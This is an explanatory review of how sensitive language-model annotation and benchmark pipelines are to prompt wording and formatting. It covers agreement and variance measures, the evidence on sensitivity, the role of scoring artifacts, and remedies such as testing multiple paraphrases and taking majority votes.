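# How much prompt wording affects language-model analysis pipelines, and whether careful prompt writing is needed for reliable results

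## What a prompt-driven pipeline is and how its sensitivity is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, picking one, and repeating. Models trained to follow instructions respond to written requests in ordinary language, called prompts. Researchers and companies now use these models for work that once took trained assistants or custom-built software, such as sorting speeches by ideology, extracting dates from contracts, scoring business plans, and summarising survey answers. A prompt-driven pipeline sends a model many items, each with the same prompt, and analyses the answers.

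Social scientists use such pipelines mainly for annotation, assigning each text a label or score according to stated rules. The practice spread faster than standards for it developed, and Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, called it "something of an academic Wild West". One worry is that two careful researchers with the same texts and question will write different prompts, and may get different results for that reason alone. Prompt sensitivity is how much outputs or scores change when the prompt changes but the intended task stays the same.

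Researchers disagree about how much prompt wording matters. Some consider it a serious source of error, while others attribute most of the reported variation to scoring rules and ambiguous tasks. A third group would use software to search for a good prompt, and a fourth thinks checking the labels matters more than refining the prompt. These groups often use different measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same labels.

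### From a speech to a statistic

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 parliamentary speeches and wants to know what share of them take an economically right-wing position. She writes a prompt template, which is a fixed text with a gap in it. A script inserts each speech into the gap, sends the result to the model and stores the answer. The answer is text, perhaps "RIGHT", perhaps "This speech leans right, although it defends the health service". A second script turns that text into a label, for example by finding whichever of the two words permitted by the prompt appears first. Once every speech has a label, the researcher reports that 54% of the speeches are right-wing.

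Her template might contain the following parts.

| Part of the prompt | In the speech example |
|---|---|
| Background context | "These speeches come from a national parliament, 1990 to 2020." |
| Task instruction | "Decide whether the speech takes an economically left or right position." |
| Definitions | "Left: wants more public spending, taxation or regulation. Right: wants less." |
| Label names | LEFT, RIGHT |
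| Demonstrations | Two short speeches, each with its correct label |
| Output format | "Answer with one word and nothing else." |
| Item | The text of one speech |

Only the item changes from call to call, so a quirk in any other part affects all 10,000 speeches, and labelling more speeches does not average it out. Demonstrations are optional, and a prompt is called few-shot if it includes them and zero-shot if it does not. The definitions usually come from a codebook, the document human annotators follow to assign labels and handle doubtful cases. Törnberg recommends developing the codebook and the prompt together by comparing the model's labels with those of human coders on a small set of texts and revising both.

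Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, represent the model's input as a single string that joins the rubric, the context, the prompt in a narrow sense (the concept and the response format), the item and the list of allowed labels. A change to the definition, such as a different criterion, and a change to the layout, such as a different line break, both give the model a different sequence of tokens, and both can shift the probabilities of the possible answers. A small shift doesn't change the label of a speech that plainly demands tax cuts, but it can change the label of a speech near the border from LEFT to RIGHT.

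### Rewording, reformatting and changing the task

Edits to a prompt fall into three groups. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, as when "Classify the speech's economic position as left or right" replaces the instruction above. A format change alters the presentation, for example by listing RIGHT before LEFT, adding blank lines, or requesting the answer in JSON, a structured data format. A task change alters what the model has to determine. If "economically left" becomes "left-wing", positions on immigration and abortion start to count. Adding the label "UNCLEAR" also changes the task, although Törnberg recommends such an option to reduce arbitrary answers.

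Only paraphrases and format changes can reveal sensitivity as defined above, because a new question should produce new answers. Researchers therefore need a rule for which edits leave the task unchanged, and their rules differ. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) requires prompts to share the same goal, intent or meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more concrete test, which an edit passes if the expected correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. The test allows typos, stray spaces, padding with special characters, added personas and paraphrases. A language model checked a sample of the edited questions, three expert annotators also checked the riskiest kinds of edit, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

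That test suits exam questions, which have an answer key independent of the prompt. The correct label for a speech depends on the definition given in the prompt. Suppose one version defines the left as wanting "a larger role for the state" and another as wanting "more redistribution". The researcher may regard these as two phrasings of one idea, but a speech calling for subsidies to arms manufacturers fits only the first. A changed label could therefore be a fault in the pipeline or the right response to a different question. Personas raise the same difficulty. Telling the model that it is an expert in public finance should not change its answer to a chemistry question, but it may well change which passages of a speech seem to matter.

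The choice of which prompt variants to compare can decide the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets a stricter rule than Romanou and colleagues by requiring variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Messing applied this rule to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four admissible variants, prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth variant lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers and many were cut off before they reached one. Messing excluded this variant, but including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. The 2.7% figure therefore applies to researchers who specify the answer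 format and vary the rest of the prompt, not to a pipeline where the format was left out by mistake and nobody checked the raw answers.

### Repeating the same prompt

Labels can also differ between two runs of the same prompt on the same speech, because many pipelines draw each token at random according to its probability. A token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Some variation remains even then, because parallel computation on graphics chips introduces tiny numerical differences that can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

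Temperature also affects how large a wording effect looks. Suppose the first version of a prompt gives LEFT a probability of 0.52 for a speech and a paraphrase gives it 0.48. At temperature zero, the first version always yields LEFT and the paraphrase always yields RIGHT, so the label seems to depend entirely on wording. If the software instead samples labels from those probabilities, two runs of the same version disagree 49.9% of the time and two runs of different versions disagree 50.1% of the time. The wording effect now looks negligible, though the underlying shift in probability is the same. Messing warns that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

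To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise, a study has to repeat each prompt as well as vary it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates two standard deviations of the answers for each model and question, one over ten random seeds with a single prompt and the other over 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they treat their estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound that may include run-to-run noise. The risk of mistaking this noise for a wording effect is larger when answers are open-ended. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model.

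### Spread in accuracy

The simplest measures compare accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly, across prompts. If five prompts score 78%, 80%, 81%, 83% and 88%, the range is 10 percentage points and the standard deviation is about 3.8. Chatterjee and colleagues note that earlier work used the range, called "performance spread", as a stand-in for sensitivity. Trying more prompts can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with five and with fifty prompts are not comparable. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow as prompts are added, but it gives little information about the worst case.

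Both measures need correct labels for comparison, and both can miss large changes. For example, in a set of ten texts, the correct label is positive for the first five and negative for the last five. Prompt A mislabels texts 1 and 6, and prompt B mislabels texts 2 and 7.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
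| Prompt A | − | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Prompt B | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

Each prompt produces labels that are 80% accurate and 50% positive, which is the true share of positives. The range and standard deviation of accuracy across prompts are therefore both zero, yet the labels differ between prompts on four of the ten texts (1, 2, 6 and 7).

The disagreement is harmless here if a researcher reports only the overall share of positives, but not if she compares groups. If the odd-numbered texts come from one party and the even-numbered texts from another, the first party has 40% positives and the second 60% under prompt A. Under prompt B, the first has 80% and the second 20%, which reverses the comparison.

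Statisticians knew of this pattern before language models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes competing models that are nearly equal in accuracy but give conflicting predictions for the same cases. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) apply the idea to prompts and find real cases like the ten-text example. When the prompt structure changed, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, stayed at about 29%, varying by 0.43 points, but its answers to 52% of the questions changed.

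### Agreement on single items

The direct remedy is to compare labels item by item. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses output consistency, the share of items with identical predictions under every template, which is 60% in the example. Ganesh and colleagues report the complement, ambiguity, which is the share of items on which at least two prompts differ, or 40% in the example. Like the range, ambiguity can rise but never fall as prompts are added, because an item counts as ambiguous if even one prompt gives a different label. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also define self-consistency for each question as the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer.

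Raw agreement has a further weakness. Two prompts that both label nearly everything LEFT will agree often, whatever the speeches contain. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from the study of human coders, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how much coders would disagree if labels were matched to texts at random. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when their disagreement equals this chance level, and negative when they disagree more than that.

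In the ten-text example, the observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.400. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 20, without replacement, differ. The pool has ten positive and ten negative labels, so 10 of the 19 labels left after the first draw differ from the first, and the chance is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.400/0.526 = 0.24. For two coders and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shortcut, alpha = 1 − (mismatched items × (total labels − 1)) / (positive labels × negative labels). In this example it gives 1 − (4 × 19)/(10 × 10), which is also 0.24.

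In Krippendorff's own illustration, two coders also disagree on four items out of ten, but their 20 labels are split into 14 of one kind and six of the other. Labels this uneven would agree more often by chance, so the same 60% raw agreement gives an alpha of only 0.095.

The effect is larger in large collections where the label is rare. Suppose two prompts each flag 400 of the 10,000 speeches as mentioning a wealth tax, but only 200 speeches are flagged by both. The prompts agree on 9,600 speeches, or 96%, but alpha is about 0.48. Alpha is the more useful warning here because half of the speeches flagged by each prompt were not flagged by the other.

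Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels. For numerical scores, it weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the values, so on a ten-point ideology scale, a 3 against a 4 lowers alpha far less than a 3 against a 9.

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) measure sensitivity as entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when all rephrasings yield the same label for an item and 1 when they spread evenly over the possible labels. In the ten-text example, four texts score 1 and six score 0, for an average of 0.4. The calculation needs no correct labels, so researchers can run it before coding any texts by hand. Errica and colleagues also measure consistency, which does need correct labels, to see whether items of the same true class respond to rephrasing in the same way. If they do, the prompt probably needs work. The model may be the problem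 if they respond erratically.

With three or more labels, accuracy also fails to distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer to every paraphrase, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out. Their index, POSIX, does not use labels. It compares the probability of a response under the prompt that produced it with the probability of the same response under another prompt with the same intent. It then averages the absolute logarithm of the ratio over all pairs of prompts, adjusting for the length of the response. POSIX therefore detects a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 even when the label stays the same, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

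### Splitting the variance

Other measures calculate the share of total variation that comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues score every answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and split the variance into differences between items, some of which are harder than others, and differences within an item across prompt variants. In the ten-text example, the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.10 is within items, so wording accounts for 62.5% of the variation in correctness even though accuracy did not change. This share also depends on the items, so a test whose items are all about equally hard will show a high percentage even if few answers change.

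Messing's version separates wording effects that the others merge. One component captures a prompt's general tendency, such as producing more RIGHT labels across the board. Another captures the interaction between prompt and item, where a prompt changes the labels of particular speeches without moving the total. In the ten-text example the general tendency is zero and the interaction carries everything. Repeated runs supply a further component. For one model at one temperature, leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of an estimated average is roughly

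item variance/N + wording variance/V + interaction variance/(N × V) + rerun variance/(N × V × R)

for N items, V prompt variants and R runs of each. With 10,000 speeches and one prompt, every term that contains N becomes very small. The wording variance is still divided by one.

### Prompt stability scoring

Törnberg proposed in 2024 that researchers run several paraphrases of a prompt on part of their data and compare the labels with Krippendorff's alpha. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg automated this in a software package, described in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2026). The procedure is modeled on content analysis, where researchers check whether one coder gives the same labels twice and whether different coders agree. Repeated runs or differently worded prompts take the place of the coders.

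Barrie and colleagues measured the first score, intra-prompt stability, by applying one prompt 30 times to up to 500 texts and computing alpha across the runs. For the second, inter-prompt stability, they used a separate paraphrasing model to write ten variants of the prompt at each of 25 settings, from close paraphrases to very loose ones, and computed alpha across the variants at each setting. They kept the end of the prompt constant to fix the output format, so that the score would reflect wording alone. One of the twelve tasks, labeling UK party manifestos as left or right, is close to the running example.

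The two scores are most informative together. An inter-prompt score of 0.75 suggests that the results are sensitive to wording if the intra-prompt score is 0.98. If the intra-prompt score is also about 0.75, repeated runs of a single prompt disagree just as much, and rewriting the instruction will probably not help. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8, a common benchmark for human coders, as a rough guide rather than a pass mark. They count only the close paraphrases as the real test, since the loose ones may describe a different task. The software lists every variant so that researchers can judge for themselves.

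The comparison with human coders is limited because two people bring separate training and blind spots to a text, whereas ten paraphrases sent to one model share that model's errors. If prompt B had made exactly the same errors as prompt A, on texts 1 and 6, alpha would have been 1 even though both prompts were wrong on a fifth of the texts. Detecting shared errors requires labels from outside the pipeline, usually human ones.

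Barrie and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score: ambiguous criteria, difficult texts, a poorly defined concept and a weak model. The cause cannot be determined from the score alone. They recommend checking first for answers in the wrong format. When they removed such answers from a task on survey respondents' most important political issue, both scores rose sharply. Removing them made little difference in a task that asked the model to infer a person's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology, where the texts held too little information for a stable answer. The full set of tests, about 3.1 million labels from GPT-3.5, cost roughly $158. A 2% sample that recovered the main patterns for most datasets cost about $3.

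## The view that wording is a serious source of error

A researcher can usually write dozens of prompts for the same task that she would defend as equally good. Researchers who regard wording as a serious source of error think that the labels from such prompts often differ enough to change a study's results, sometimes including which findings reach statistical significance. Someone who runs only one prompt cannot see these differences. The evidence for this view first came from benchmark scores and now also comes from annotation, model evaluation and the analysis of scientific data.

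### Early evidence from formats and paraphrases

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting alone. They kept the demonstrations the same and used a grammar to generate formats an ordinary user might choose, varying the capitalisation of field names such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 percentage points more accurate with one format than with another.

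Typical effects were much smaller. Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. Still, one task in five had a gap of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over a larger set of formats.

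Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model does not make a comparison fair.

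In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed faulty versions by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. They added a smaller set of human-written paraphrases for 14 more tasks, so the study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million answers. The main tests used 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), including Flan-T5, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon. A small additional test used four OpenAI models.

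Mizrahi and colleagues measured whether models ranked in the same order under differently worded instructions, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. One model, T0pp, ranked first on a task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%.

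Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Each instruction was tried on only 100 items, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score five points higher or lower on a random sample of that size. The most discordant pair among 200 paraphrases will therefore look more discordant than it is. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, since the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

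The models in both studies are now several generations old. Chat training, which makes models better at following requests, did not solve the problem at first. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

According to the same review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), scores also varied slightly more across prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one, although the larger model scored higher on average. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), however, attributes much of the reported sensitivity to the early scoring methods.

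### Separators between examples

Formatting effects persisted in the next generation of models. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Su and colleagues could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the separator. Using a larger model didn't reduce the effect on a test of everyday reasoning, where the gap was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version.

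GPT-4o had an even wider gap on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". However, it averaged 69.3% across all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, and the much more common line break was among the best separators. Naming the separator in the prompt also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points, and zero-shot prompts contain no such separators. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that meaningless characters can affect a model's answers, but weaker evidence that they make a sensibly formatted pipeline unreliable.

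### Rewording in annotation tasks

In their strategy-research study, Camuffo and colleagues tested rewordings of a question that a management researcher might really ask. They gave a language model descriptions of two business models, A and B, and asked which one an investor would think more likely to succeed. Restructuring the question's clauses moved the answers 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns moved them 16.5 points from the original. Replacing words with synonyms moved them only 3.2 points, within the range of chance.

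These shifts suggest that changing a prompt's sentence structure could affect the answers more than changing the question. When Camuffo and colleagues asked which business model was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, the answers moved by 12.7 points.

All of these figures come from a single pair of business models. Camuffo and colleagues ran each wording 20 times, but repeated runs on one pair don't show how wording affects answers about other texts. For a pair with a clear winner, the answers might not have changed with the wording at all.

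Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, used many more items. The first task was to sort 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the kind of answer they call for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same labels, half formal and half conversational, and ran them at temperature zero. Accuracy across the prompts ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

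GPT-4o mini did best with a prompt that told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected. It did worst with one that asked what kind of answer the asker would expect. Neither prompt defined the labels, and the line between "entity" and "description" is not obvious, so a codebook might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, one person wrote all 20 prompts, and Liu points out that prompts by different researchers would probably vary more.

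The second task was to rate 1,200 claims checked by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu measured how close each rating was to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 for GPT-4o mini and between 0.692 and 0.721 for Llama. Liu concludes that rewording has little effect on tasks that rely on factual knowledge. The individual ratings do not fully support this, because many changed even though the averages were stable. Two prompts gave the same rating to only 46% to 71% of the claims, depending on the pair.

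### Stable answers that depend on the prompt

Rerunning the same prompt, a common check on reliability, cannot detect sensitivity to wording. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Over ten runs of the same prompt, each model returned almost identical lists. Riasat then compared the lists from two wordings with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (equivalent to 17 shared genes), 0.08 for Gemini 3 (3 shared genes) and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 (all 20). Rerunning one prompt on Gemini 3 would not have revealed that the other wording replaced 17 of the 20 genes.

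However, one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size. These are different criteria for ranking genes, and Riasat acknowledges that the models may have responded to this difference. A list can also be wrong even if different prompts produce it. In another test with the same table, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that were not in it.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. LLM-as-a-judge means using a language model to rate another model's output, which closely resembles annotation. The researchers took established rating prompts, generated four paraphrases of each, and had people check that the meaning had not changed. They ran the prompts on 12 datasets with five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi-K2.5, at a temperature close to zero.

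Their main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of the same prompt but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. When human annotators worked from the same set of reworded instructions, their kappa was 0.80. The changes in wording apparently affected people's ratings less than the models' ratings.

| What the model rated | Scale | Average kappa across wordings |
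|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply is specific | Yes/no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 |
| Whether two texts match in content | 1–5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 |
| Overall quality of an open-ended answer | 1–10 | 0.28 |
| Overall quality of a reply in a dialogue | Yes/no | 0.26 |

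Agreement was highest where the model could compare an answer with evidence or a reference, and lowest for overall quality. Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning between the prompts. One prompt asks whether a reply is understandable, and its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. The usual form of Fleiss' kappa also treats scores of 7 and 8 as complete disagreement, which lowers the figure for the ten-point scale.

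Rewording the prompt at near-zero temperature lowered kappa from 0.89 to 0.40. When Subasic and colleagues instead kept the same prompt and raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39. Rewording therefore disturbed the ratings about as much as ordinary random sampling did, which suggests that many of the ratings were close calls that any small disturbance could change.

The evidence from healthcare is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam dataset, and concluded that their unpredictability is unacceptable in clinical use. Yet the share of valid responses fell only from 98–99% with the original text to about 96% after changes of vocabulary and 93–95% after changes of sentence structure. Some substitutions also changed the meaning,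 such as replacing "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". Alkaeed also reworded the clinical cases, which would be the items in a pipeline, so the study has little bearing on how to write the template.

### A proposed mechanism

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. A language model converts a prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) and transforms them in a series of layers. Let h be the vector at the end of the prompt after some layer. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the model as a function that takes h and returns log π(y | h), the log probability that the next token is y. In most of their tests, y is the correct answer.

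Two prompts with the same meaning produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁, that differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in a function by multiplying its slope at the starting point by the distance moved:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists the slope in every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Leaving out the error of the approximation, this gives an upper bound:

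|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

Suppose the first prompt gives the label RIGHT a probability of 0.40, the gradient has length 0.1 and the two vectors are 0.5 apart. The bound is then 0.05, so the probability under the second prompt must be between 0.38 and 0.42. If the vectors are 5 apart, the bound is 0.5 and the range widens to between 0.24 and 0.66, which is enough to change the label.

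Rewording would therefore be harmless if the model mapped prompts with the same meaning to nearly the same point. Liu and Chu argue that language models do not do this. They found that pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of an image classifier, but the distance between equivalent prompts in Llama-3.2-3B grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank in later layers, but the bound still rose.

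To test the account, Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and ran them on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Within each model family, a higher average bound was associated with a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced sensitivity. Reordering tokens moved the vectors further than swapping in synonyms, and typos moved them further than paraphrases. The result for reordering fits Camuffo and colleagues' finding that sentence structure mattered more than synonyms.

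The account has gaps. A high upper bound allows a large change in probability but does not imply one. The Taylor approximation is reliable only for small distances, and a distance of 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so they can be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this rescaling, and it could grow across layers just because the vectors get longer. The intervention is better evidence, although making the vectors identical partway through the model should make the outputs more alike anyway.

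Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. This does not show that the template mostly determines the label, because a template that raises the raw scores of all the options equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

### What these researchers recommend

These researchers all recommend against relying on a single prompt. Sclar and colleagues want model evaluations to report the range of scores across plausible prompt formats. Mizrahi and colleagues would choose the summary score according to its purpose. A developer choosing a model for one product can compare each model's score on its best prompt, while someone interested in general robustness should look at the average over many prompts. For annotation, Camuffo and colleagues suggest three to five paraphrases of the prompt,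 10 to 20 runs of each when the output is a single label, and preferably models from two different families.

Several of these researchers also combine answers from different prompts. Liu took the majority label over several prompts. For GPT-4o mini on the TREC questions, agreement between results rose from 0.71 with single prompts to about 0.95 with majority votes over ten prompts, and accuracy improved by about 9%. Ten prompts cost ten times as much as one, but Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit of combining five prompts for about twice the cost of a single prompt. As Liu notes, majority voting cannot correct an error that most of the prompts share. It can also make such an error look more trustworthy by removing the disagreement around it.

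### Tests on recent frontier models

The main weakness of this view is that much of its evidence comes from small or old models, or from a single task. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but their comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 measures how closely the two models agree, so it does not isolate how much GPT-5.1's ratings change when the prompt changes.

Direct tests on stronger models give mixed results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. Their accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, with no significant differences between the conditions. Equal accuracy can hide changed answers, but GPT-5 made so few errors that fewer than 3% of its answers could have switched between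 right and wrong from one condition to another.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which four models read 262 prompts about what to deal with first, along with paraphrases that had passed a strict check for equivalent meaning. The prompts had no single correct answer. The paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall choices. This result applies to close, screened rewordings and, according to the paper, should not be extended to arbitrary ones.

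Results on open-ended tasks look less stable when the prompt is reworded. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how novel its structure is. Across six wordings that swapped terms such as "imagine" and "picture" or "creature" and "organism", Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, so run-to-run variation probably explains some of the spread.

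Using a larger model or having it reason before answering does not reliably help either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Within the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

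These tests suggest that wording matters little when a strong model answers a question with a definite answer, and more when the task calls for judgement or invention. Much social-science annotation falls between these two kinds of task, and none of these studies ran the newest models on a large annotation dataset with many checked paraphrases of the prompt.

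## The view that scoring rules and ambiguous tasks explain most of the variation

Some researchers accept that rewording a prompt changes scores, but they doubt that wording is the main reason scores vary. Scoring programs often mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected, and different prompts lead to different forms. Many texts and codebooks also allow more than one reasonable label, and human coders disagree about those texts too. If these two explanations cover most of the variation, a researcher with 10,000 speeches to label should work on her codebook and the script that reads the answers, and need not worry much about phrasing.

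### How a scoring program can reject a correct answer

Benchmarks score thousands of answers automatically, usually by log-likelihood scoring or answer matching. In log-likelihood scoring, the scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to each permitted label as the next token after the prompt, and counts the most probable label as the answer, so the model writes no text. In answer matching, the model writes freely, and the program searches the text for a label or compares its words with those of a reference answer.

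Log-likelihood scoring becomes unreliable when the model is unlikely to output any of the labels. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, gave Llama models bare prompts, which contained the text to classify but no instruction or list of labels. Many sensitivity studies took this style from the original GPT-3 paper. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted news articles into four topics this way, the four labels together received a probability of about 0.055%, so the program was ranking continuations that the model would almost never have produced.

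Pecher and colleagues' view that such choices are more or less random is too strong for the news task. Prompts with below-average label probabilities still got 66% of the articles right, whereas guessing would get 25%. Prompts with above-average label probabilities got 75% right.

Answer matching can fail more badly. On film reviews, the same model with the same bare prompts scored 69% under log-likelihood scoring and 4% under answer matching. The model often continued describing the film, so the program found neither "positive" nor "negative" in the text. Adding an instruction and the list of labels raised the answer-matching score to 73%. Word-overlap scoring has a related flaw. On a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual word-overlap score gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years". A prompt that elicits numerals will then score higher than one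 that elicits words, even if the answers are equally correct.

### Replacing the scoring program with a judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues tested how much sensitivity to prompt wording remains with better scoring. They ran four small open models and three commercial ones, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the usual scoring rules with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and decided whether the model's answer matched the reference answer.

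The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% (chance level with four options) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The templates may explain this. Eight of the 12 mark the options with letters and four with numbers. One template includes an instruction to reply with the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D right after the prompt are a poor measure of which option it would choose.

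Better scoring also made comparisons between models more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. The correlation is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations, with the same models in both columns of each row.

| Benchmark | Models | Usual scoring rules | LLM judge |
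|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
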